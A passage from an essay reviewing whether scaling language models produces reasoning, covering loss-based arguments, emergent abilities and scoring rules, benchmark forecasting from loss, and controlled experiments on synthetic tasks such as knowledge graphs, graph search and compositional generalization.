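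Correlations between pairs of variables also can't explain how low the loss gets. Suppose each text has three symbols, each 0 or 1. The first two are coin tosses, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. No two symbols are correlated, so the covariance matrix is the same as for three independent coin tosses. A model that used only the covariance would have a loss of 0.69 nats on the third symbol, while a model that had learned the rule would reach zero. Two models can therefore have loss curves of the same shape at different heights, and the difference can come from structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

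The argument completely refutes the inference from the shape of the curve to reasoning, so the case for scale has to rest on how low the loss is. But it gives no reason to think that transformers trained on text lack structure. Random features can produce a power law, but transformers may get theirs in a different way, and Maloney and colleagues did not show a random-feature model reaching a transformer's loss on text.

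### Predicting text by working out what produced it

Branwen argues that predicting people's writing well enough requires the reasoning behind it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the same argument using the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective announces the murderer's name. Sutskever argued that a model that predicts that name well must have understood the story. The same argument applies to predicting the next line of a proof or the result of an experiment in a research paper.

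Reducible loss is the average gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones, so it is zero only if the two agree in every context that occurs. A model with no reducible loss would continue a proof as its author might. It would also continue a careless argument carelessly, because people write careless arguments. But it could do anything in contexts that never occur, such as a chain of premises longer than any in the text, because those contexts have no weight in the average.

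Approaching the limit also doesn't require any particular method. In the post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse describes a program that stores its training text in a table, looks up whatever it is given, and guesses at random if it finds no match. With enough data and memory, this program would also get arbitrarily close to the irreducible loss. If falling loss eventually guaranteed general intelligence, the table would become generally intelligent too. Nobody could build such a program, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and most long strings in a new text would be missing from any table. A real model has to compress its training text instead, so Sutskever's argument depends on the compression hypothesis that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin identified.

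The argument that low loss implies reasoning is much weaker at any loss that a real model reaches. Suppose a detective novel has six suspects, and a model that has understood nothing gives each of them equal probability. Its loss on the murderer's name is about 1.8 nats. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long, a model that identified the murderer with certainty would lower its average loss by only about 0.00002 nats per token. The real gain from understanding the plot is larger, because it would also help the model predict other sentences.

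### How an average can hide an ability

A model can get much better at multi-step inference while its average loss barely changes. Suppose 1 percent of tokens need such inference, and the model's loss on them falls from 3.0 to 0.5 nats. Its typical probability for the right token then rises from 5 percent to 61 percent. If the average loss over all tokens was 2.0 nats, this improvement lowers it by 1 percent of 2.5, or 0.025 nats, to 1.975.

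By Kaplan's compute law, with an exponent of 0.050, the same fall would come from 29 percent more compute. If the formula includes a floor, the fall takes about 70 percent more compute with Hoffmann's constants and somewhat over double the original compute with Besiroglu's, but even that is a small step on a chart covering many orders of magnitude. The 3 percent gap between Kaplan's wide and deep transformers would be 0.06 nats here, more than twice the effect of learning to reason. The loss curve would therefore look almost the same whether or not a model learned multi-step inference.

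The reducible loss on this 1 percent of tokens can be at most 100 times the overall reducible loss, which would happen if all of it were concentrated there. For Chinchilla, that allows 16 to 23 nats per token. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so Chinchilla's average loss guarantees nothing about these tokens. Guaranteeing a reducible loss below 0.1 nats on them would require an overall reducible loss below 0.001 nats. If the fitted curves held that far, reaching it would take between 10^12 and 10^15 times Chinchilla's compute.

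Models may well learn inference long before a low average loss requires it, which would be consistent with Michaud's list of skills. But the reason to expect this would then be a view about how training works, not the low loss. The improvement is hard to see in the average loss, but a researcher who could identify the 1 percent of tokens that depend on inference and measure their loss separately would see it drop by more than 80 percent.

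### Equal loss, different ability

In the dilution example, the two models' losses differ slightly. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that even models with the same loss can differ in ability. They trained networks to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, which is a different task from next-token prediction but uses the same kind of loss. The text came from artificial sources, including a random grammar and an existing language model limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Because the team knew each source exactly, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they came close to it.

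At that point the loss stopped improving, but with further training the models kept getting better at tasks such as identifying which grammatical symbol lay behind a sentence. Larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues could also deliberately reduce a model's later usefulness, without changing its loss, by adding a training objective. They then considered a lookup table that holds exactly the right probabilities and so has the lowest possible loss. A simple classifier did worse using those probabilities than using a trained network's internal representations.

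The researchers traced the differences between models with the same loss to the training algorithm. Among the many parameter settings with the same loss, standard training tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, and flatter regions correlated with better performance on the later tasks. This partly favours scale, since a larger model can be better than its loss suggests. It also means a theory that looks only at loss, as Arora and Goyal's does, leaves out something that affects ability. However, the experiments tested classification rather than chains of inference, and the team noted that no model of real text can yet be trained to its lowest possible loss.

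*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* splits the average loss exactly into three parts to find which of them scales, using the rank of the correct token in the model's list of candidates. Error-entropy measures how widely the ranks of the correct tokens are spread. Self-alignment measures how well the model's probabilities match how often it is wrong, and confidence measures how much probability it puts on correct tokens overall. Across 32 models covering five orders of magnitude in size, only error-entropy followed a power law at all reliably. It made up nearly 90 percent of the loss in small models and a falling share in larger ones, which the paper gives as the reason the loss curve bends.

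Error-entropy has a modest advantage over ordinary loss. With all models pooled, a power law explained 86 percent of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text, against 84 percent for the loss. On general web text, the loss fitted slightly better in two of the three model families. Rank is closer than probability to what people mean by a right answer, since a model that always picks its top-ranked token is right whenever the correct token ranks first. But error-entropy would be zero if the correct token always ranked second, just as it would if the token always ranked first. Like the loss, it is also an average over all tokens, so it hides rare abilities.

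### What kind of program training finds

If low loss doesn't settle whether a network reasons, we need to ask what sort of program it learns as its loss falls. A long exchange in the comments under Skalse's post was mainly about this question. One commenter made the most careful case for scale, arguing that some text on the internet records people using logic and testing hypotheses, so the simplest program that predicts the text well plausibly does those things too.

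Skalse answered that a language model almost certainly doesn't learn the simplest program. It might instead learn a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb that together produce convincing text. Skalse compared this to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, trained on the same text as GPT-3. It would probably write impressively, and it would keep improving with more data, yet few people expect general intelligence from a big enough random forest. The comparison is apt because Sharma and Kaplan were partly inspired by power laws in random forests.

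The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that intelligence might itself be a huge collection of rules of thumb and that even a random forest might achieve it. Skalse had cited research in which models coped with scrambled word order as a sign that they were doing something shallow. The commenter replied that a model guessing the missing number in "= 32 44 +" still does best if it can add and subtract.

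Skalse also borrowed an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, which suggests that thoughts have parts that combine by rules, as sentences do. On this account, neural networks don't naturally represent things that way. The commenter objected that this and most of Skalse's other arguments would also prove that humans can't reason, since brains are finite networks of neurons too. That is a good reply to any argument about what networks can represent, but Skalse was arguing about what gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of parameters to lower the loss) tends to find. The reply works less well there, because brains don't start blank and most likely don't learn by gradient descent.

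Skalse's clearest illustration is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples only. Every odd number ends in 1, so nothing in the training data teaches the network that the last digit can be 0, and it fails on even numbers. The network is able to represent the trivial rule of copying, but training doesn't lead it there. Skalse was collecting arguments rather than endorsing them, and did not claim that the same must be true of transformers. The example shows that a test of whether a network has learned a rule must include kinds of input that were missing from its training data. This network could score perfectly on any number of new odd examples without having learned to copy even numbers. Loss on held-out text has the same weakness, because held-out text comes from the same sources as the training text.

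## How benchmark scores follow loss

A benchmark can measure an ability that the average loss over all tokens hides, because every question in it requires that ability. If scores rose steadily as the loss fell, researchers could use scaling laws to forecast abilities as well as loss. Some scores do rise this way, but others stay no better than guessing over a wide range of scale and then climb. Researchers have argued about whether the climb reflects a sudden change in the models or results from how people score and compare them.

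### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models, because their scores show no trend. The paper takes its examples from published results. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion did far better.

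Multi-step math word problems are the example closest to structured reasoning. Prompting LaMDA to write a chain of thought before its answer worked better than asking for the answer directly in the version with 68 billion parameters, which took about 10^23 operations to train, but not in smaller versions.

One of Wei's cases is fairly direct evidence for scale alone. The Word in Context benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM had neither of the changes they suggested, but its 540-billion-parameter version later beat chance, scoring much higher than the 62-billion-parameter version.

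Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. Better data or extra training can lower it. Even a model with 40 million parameters did better at eight-digit addition when it was trained to write out intermediate results than it did without them.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules had created most of these jumps. They assumed that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If mistakes are independent, the score on such a test is the probability of getting one token right, raised to the power of the number of tokens in the answer.

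The same arithmetic applies to a chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model has the same chance of getting each one right.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps in 50 | Chance that all 50 are right | Chance that all 200 are right, in a longer problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

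The number of mistakes falls steadily, to about a tenth with each row, but a score that counts only fully correct answers rises from almost nothing to a clear majority. On a test of 100 problems, the first model would more often than not get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in benchmark scores depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict rule but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the jumps that others had identified occurred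 under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and nothing otherwise, so raising the right option from 10 to 40 percent earns no credit if a wrong option has 45.

Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only models whose outputs they had, so the 92 percent figure doesn't mean that a gentler scoring rule would remove each of those jumps. When they switched to the Brier score for LaMDA, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared. Wei and colleagues had already seen something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were flat. But they could not use the loss to predict when a score would start to rise. They also thought that the lack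 of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because abilities appeared just as suddenly on many classification tasks.

Compounding explains why a curve is flat at first, but not why it then rises fast. In Schaeffer's formula, a longer answer moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. If the loss on each step fell as slowly as the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula, moving down one row of the table would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters. For a score to jump within a tenfold increase in model size, mistakes on the task must fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text. In its slides on the paper, the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) got a sharp jump from Schaeffer's formula by using an exponent of 10, more than ten times Chinchilla's.

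GPT-3's addition results also don't fit a fixed error rate per step. It got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, which corresponds to about 93 percent accuracy per digit. At that rate it would have scored 74 percent on four-digit sums and 69 percent on five-digit sums, but it scored about 25 and 10 percent. Its accuracy per digit must have fallen as the sums got longer.

The jump is real for anyone who needs the whole answer, whatever caused it. A proof with 45 valid steps and 5 invalid ones does not establish its conclusion. Accuracy on each step improved only gradually between the first two rows of the table, but the first model is useless for a 50-step problem and the second usually solves it. Structured reasoning depends on chaining steps, so a strict score that requires every step to be correct is often the right one for it. Single-step scores are more useful for forecasting, and forecasters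 could have used them to predict the rise.

### Thresholds in the loss

Comparing models by size can mislead, because Chinchilla outperformed the much larger Gopher. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore plotted scores against loss. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks.

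At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. Scores rose steadily from the start on eight benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other four, models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were the exam benchmark MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

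Du and colleagues then tested Schaeffer's explanation by rescoring the two exam benchmarks. The probability that models gave to the right option started to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but before the threshold no model beat 0.75, the score of a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 percent. The early improvement may therefore not support Schaeffer, since it is what one would see if models were only becoming less confident in their wrong guesses.

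This is good evidence that scoring rules don't create every threshold, but it doesn't extend to the mathematics problems. On those, models wrote out a chain of thought and got credit only for a correct final answer, so they had to get several steps right. Du and colleagues did not rescore these answers. Errors compounding across steps may therefore explain the threshold on GSM8K, even if they can't explain the one on MMLU.

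Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. All of them stayed near chance on the same four benchmarks, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extend. The loss threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and how that text is split into tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9. They cautioned that larger scales might not bring any new thresholds.

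### The part played by chance

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, but training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 different seeds at each size. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, and the test problems used longer numbers.

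The runs formed two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size would see a jump if one run failed and the run at the next size succeeded, or a smooth line if successive runs fell in the same group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers instead of exact matches, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

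One change was abrupt. Single-layer models of every width got perfect scores on sums of the lengths they were trained on but never solved the longer ones. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, although most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Learning the task seems to require a minimum size, but a researcher who trains only one model per size may not notice the ability until well above it.

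Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset each model's last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored either near zero or at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25 percent or higher.

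In the runs near zero, the model had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so this split has more to do with format than with knowledge or reasoning. Format could also explain part of Du's threshold on MMLU, but probably not all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading benchmark with much the same format, improved from the start in Du's experiments. Du and colleagues attributed the difference to MMLU being harder.

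Another experiment tested more directly whether models learn rules. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples consistent with two different rules. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct grammatical rule to new sentences every time, but some applied the wrong rule every time, even though the models differed only in their random seeds.

For commercial models, this means success or failure in one expensive training run is weak evidence about what other runs of the same size would do. The ICML 2026 summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* advises against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model. But the experiments used small models, and the Qwen runs only imitated independent pretraining. Nobody knows how much chance affects frontier models.

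### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

To forecast a score, researchers need a formula that links it to the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on a fixed sample of web text, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. When the loss is high, the exponential term is tiny and the error stays near ε. The error falls as the loss falls, but the irreducible loss limits how low the error can go. Schaeffer's compounding formula is a special case in which ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer.

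Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. Using runs that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model across 17 tasks. For one collection, the prediction was within 0.05 percent of the true value, and for the worst of the three it was within 3 percent. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, they were off by 26 to 82 percent. An average can be easier to predict than its parts because errors in opposite directions cancel.

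The success with the average also depended on which tasks it included. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. This filter was reasonable for a study of measurable trends, but it excluded tasks on which small models scored near chance, where a later jump would be hardest to predict.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre's results. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved along a curve that closely fit a simple formula. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds.

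- Inverse: the score got worse as the loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changed direction, for instance by falling and then rising in a U shape.
- Noisy: there was a trend, but the scores were widely scattered around it.
- Trendless: there was no clear trend.
- Breakthrough: the score followed an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise after a flat stretch.

Some scores follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, so a decline among small models may not continue in large ones. Chance differences between training runs can produce this shape. In another of Zhao's experiments, on a counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

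Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. Training losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data, so the models need a common validation text, held back from training. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, although the CoQA scores were the same.

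Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. A separate study by Magnusson and colleagues included ten of the same tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared across Gadre's wider range.

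Lourie and colleagues relied on models trained for two earlier studies, which they acknowledged might share biases they had missed. They also limited their conclusion to current practice, since better methods of measurement might make tasks more predictable. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters in Gadre's study and 1 billion in Magnusson's. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, all of Gadre's runs used fewer than 10^22 operations. In Wei's examples, GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, and writing out a chain of thought began to help LaMDA at about 10^23. A task that showed no trend in this data could therefore still improve at a larger scale. The 39 percent figure measures how often small models gave a usable forecast, not how often larger models improve.

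### When equal loss means equal ability

In other work, loss appears to predict task scores much better. Lourie and colleagues cite several papers, including *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* by Huang and colleagues (2024), that found a roughly linear relation between task scores and a simple transformation of the loss. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines the relation. They varied the training text, architecture, model size, tokenization and training settings, and measured how the loss on general text related to the loss on correct answers in nine benchmarks.

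When the training text stayed the same, the relation between validation loss and benchmark loss hardly changed. Even Mamba, an architecture without attention, followed nearly the same curve as a transformer. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Two transformers with 417 million parameters had the same average loss, 3.58, across five validation texts. The one trained on educational web pages had a loss of 2.24 on the correct answers in MMLU, while the one trained on C4 had a loss of 5.33. So when two commercial models differ in both size and training data, the larger one's higher score doesn't by itself show an effect of scale.

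However, Mayilvahanan measures loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. A model can give more probability to the right answer while also giving more to the wrong ones, so its choice may not improve. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve just as well as on other tests.

Most of the apparent conflict with Lourie's results disappears once we separate whether models with equal loss have equal ability from whether anyone can predict the ability that will come with a loss no model has reached. Du's results suggest that equal loss can mean equal ability even when that ability can't be predicted in advance, since models of different sizes followed the same curve on MMLU but the curve was flat until the threshold. Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept both findings in a later paper, *Small-Scale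 Experiments* (2026). They rely on Mayilvahanan's result to compare models trained on the same text, but repeat that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. They also show that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, models of 4 million to 34 million parameters showed no scaling law even for loss, but with 256 combinations an accurate one appeared. Poor tuning may therefore make small-scale trends look more erratic than they are.

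Even with the same training text, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Zhao's Qwen runs split into two groups by MMLU score, though their training losses formed a single smooth peak. Liu and colleagues had also found differences between models with equal loss, but Du and colleagues pointed out that those models, unlike large language models, were close to the lowest possible loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention an exception that bears on reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues had found that adding layers gradually during training changed how loss translated into accuracy.

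Loss may be an imperfect guide to benchmark scores partly because it is an average over tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast benchmark scores from a model's earlier scores and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. A standard formula based on the average loss was off by 3.6, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, a version of the network that received average probabilities did worse than one that received no information about loss. The individual probabilities evidently carry information about abilities that is lost in the average, as the example of rare inference tokens in the previous section would suggest.

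### How much of this evidence concerns reasoning

The tasks that follow loss most predictably mostly don't test multi-step reasoning. The eight smooth benchmarks in Du's study tested factual recall, reading and common sense, while both mathematics benchmarks had a threshold. Mayilvahanan's nine benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of common sense and school or exam knowledge. Gadre's 17 tasks included a few from BIG-Bench that involve following rules, such as completing sequences of brackets, but these were a small part of the average that Gadre and colleagues predicted well. The four tasks for which they listed separate predictions covered everyday situations, elementary science and guessing the last word of a passage.

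According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), nobody had tested earlier methods of predicting task scores on two kinds of hard reasoning problem, graduate-level science questions and olympiad programming. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 on short programming problems show that scores can be predicted for some tasks with several steps, provided that small models sometimes succeed. Among tasks on which small models never succeed, larger models later succeeded on some, as PaLM did on Word in Context, but the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were still at chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks in 2022. A forecaster could not have used the loss or the scores of smaller models to tell in advance which of these tasks larger models would succeed on.

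## Controlled experiments on scale and reasoning

When a model solves a benchmark problem, it may have worked out the answer or recalled something similar from its training text. It is hard to tell which with commercial models, because the text contains trillions of tokens and outsiders can't inspect it. Some researchers therefore create the training data themselves. They invent a small world with known rules, train a model on some of its facts, and test the model on other facts it has never seen but could infer.

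Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, took an early step in this direction by controlling the problems, though not the pretraining. They tested models on multiplication, a logic puzzle known as Einstein's puzzle, and a dynamic programming problem, which is solved by combining the solutions to smaller problems. They found limits whether they gave the models a few examples, trained them on questions and answers, or trained them to write out the steps. They also looked for surface patterns that let a model get part of an answer right without the full calculation. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without being able to multiply the full numbers.

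### Memorization in larger models

In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch only on knowledge graphs, which are collections of three-part facts such as "Washington, is the capital of, USA". The training data might include the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father, but omit the fact that A is C's grandfather. In the test, the model must complete an omitted fact by picking the missing entity from ten options without writing out any steps. This is implicit reasoning, in which the inference has to happen within the network's layers.

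Wang and colleagues tested models with 300,000 to 1.3 billion parameters, starting with a real graph, a sample of Google's Freebase with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. As the models grew, the loss on the training facts fell steadily, but the loss on unseen facts fell and then rose. The largest models also chose the right option slightly less often. The team concluded that having too many parameters can impair reasoning because the model memorizes the training facts instead.

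The revised version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2026), makes the weaker claim that larger models can match the best result but aren't needed to reach it, and that they may get worse at unseen facts if trained too long. The first version compared models after the same number of training steps. The second uses each model's best checkpoint and defines "optimal size" as the size of the smallest model that gets close to the lowest achievable loss, although the measurements behind its scaling law still come from step 10,000.

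By that step, a model had gone through the Freebase sample about 33 times, and through a synthetic graph of 100,000 facts about 100 times. Wang and colleagues also used no weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters that discourages memorization. They defended the repetition by pointing out that ordinary text also repeats facts many times, though in different words. Even so, the U shape reflects larger models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of facts, and Kaplan's joint formula also predicts little benefit from enlarging a model in that situation.

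To find out what determines the best size, the team generated synthetic graphs whose rules chained two to four facts together. Graphs with more facts, more entities or more types of relation needed larger models, while the number of rules made little difference. One measure, which they called graph search entropy, summarized most of this:

H = n × (log λ + r)

Here n is the number of entities, and the bracket is the average information in one step of a random walk through the graph. The term log λ measures how unpredictable the next entity is when the walk is as unpredictable as the graph allows, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked. The term r measures how unpredictable the type of relation is.

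Each extra bit of H raised the best size by about 124 parameters, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. Another 100,000 bits would require about 12 million more parameters. A straight line explained 85 percent of the variation in best size among the synthetic graphs and closely predicted the best size for the Freebase sample. Wang and colleagues contrasted their figure with an earlier estimate that models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times as much. But the two figures refer to different kinds of bits, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder reasoning is than recall.

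These results are not evidence against scaling parameters and data together. Adding facts raised both the best accuracy and the best model size, as ordinary scaling laws would suggest. If the facts in internet text form a far more complex graph than the ones tested here, the same law would predict a much larger best model size.

The multiple-choice test is also an imperfect measure of inference, because the nine wrong options were random entities and a model could rule out many of them just by knowing what kind of entity usually follows a relation. Wang and colleagues cautioned that their results don't apply directly to pretraining on ordinary text.

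### New combinations of familiar parts

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that larger models could generalize compositionally, meaning they could solve new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. The parts were modules, each a table of weights. Adding a few modules together produced a small network that turned a list of input numbers into output numbers. The model under test received the input numbers and a description of the mixture, and had to produce that network's outputs. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, and with 32 there are more than 900,000 ways to choose six.

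The models were plain feedforward networks without attention, ranging from tens of thousands of parameters to about 100 million. Larger models, and models trained on more tasks, handled unseen combinations better. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules taken three at a time, large enough networks accounted for 95 to 100 percent of the variation in the correct outputs on unseen combinations. This held whether the description of the mixture was a code, a sentence or a set of examples.

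A larger network can memorize more tasks, so it could have failed on new combinations, as Wang's largest models did on new facts. The results probably differ partly because Redhardt and colleagues drew fresh input numbers throughout training instead of repeating a fixed set. They also proved that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination takes exponentially more. They did not prove that training will always find that solution.

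Success required every module to appear in training and no group of modules to appear only with one another. Performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare. The paper was first titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (2025), and the later title's "can lead" fits these conditions better. The modules were also added together, so their order didn't matter, whereas a proof depends on the order of its steps.

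*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared composition with analogy in the same small transformers. The composition task required chaining two relations. For example, if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. In the analogy task, two groups of entities had the same pattern of relations, and the model had to match an entity in one group with the entity that played the same role in the other, as the sun in the solar system corresponds to the nucleus in an atom.

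The standard model had one layer and a width of 128, so it represented each token with 128 numbers. The team varied the number of layers and the width, which ranged from 64 to 512. Composition improved steadily with size, but analogy did not. Models with a width of 64 almost never learned analogy, those with widths of 128 and 256 were more likely to, and learning it became harder again at a width of 512.

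Deeper models also did worse at analogy, but they performed well once the team tried other learning rates. Tuning therefore caused at least part of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues had also found that small models were very sensitive to tuning. By the paper's definitions, the default setting has ten matches between the groups and holds back a tenth of them for testing, so a run's analogy score depends on a single pair. These results are a reason not to assume that all kinds of inference scale alike, but they are weak evidence that analogy does not improve with scale.

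### Learning to search for a proof

Unlike chaining two given relations, constructing a proof can require a model to choose among several applicable rules, most of which may not lead to the conclusion. Saparov and colleagues (2024) isolated this difficulty in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They gave small transformers a network of points joined by one-way links, along with a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a route to the goal.

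The task is equivalent to finding a proof from if-then statements. Suppose Alice is a mammal, mammals have fur, animals with fur shed, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. The right first step in proving that Alice can shiver is "Alice is warm-blooded", but "Alice has fur" looks just as good until one checks where it leads.

The team generated new problems throughout training, so the model could not rely on memorizing old ones. Trained on 883 million examples, a six-layer transformer learned to search networks of up to 41 points almost perfectly, provided that the examples included enough problems with long routes. Long searches are exponentially rare in randomly generated networks, and a model trained on such networks did poorly on searches of as few as five steps. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing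 longer.

Saparov and colleagues examined the trained models and worked out how they searched. For every point at once, the model stores the set of other points that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. This is a general procedure rather than a collection of memorized routes, but the number of layers limits how far it can search.

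With the model size and the number of examples fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the networks of points grew. Making the model bigger did not help. On networks of up to 31 points, model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to find the solution. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier to learn, but large networks remained difficult. With the search written out, larger models needed fewer examples but used more compute overall, because each example took much more compute to process.

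Saparov and colleagues concluded that scaling up transformers with standard training will not produce robust search, though they allowed that much larger models might be different. The results support the narrower claim that, at the sizes they tested, the obstacle was finding the solution during training rather than model capacity.

The need for data may be a more serious obstacle. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models built like GPT-2 can learn to chain facts without writing out steps, but the training data they need grows exponentially with task difficulty. For example, if each extra step required ten times the data, a thousand times the data would add only three steps.

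### The symbolic-level standard

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, argue that no amount of data or training time would enable a network that learns from examples to reason at the symbolic level, even about syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each of the form "all X are Y", "some X are Y", "no X are Y" or "some X are not Y". There are 256 syllogisms, of which 24 are valid. By their standard, a network reasons at the symbolic level if it can recognize every valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data. Their alternative, Sphere Neural Networks, constructs a diagram of each syllogism instead of learning from examples.

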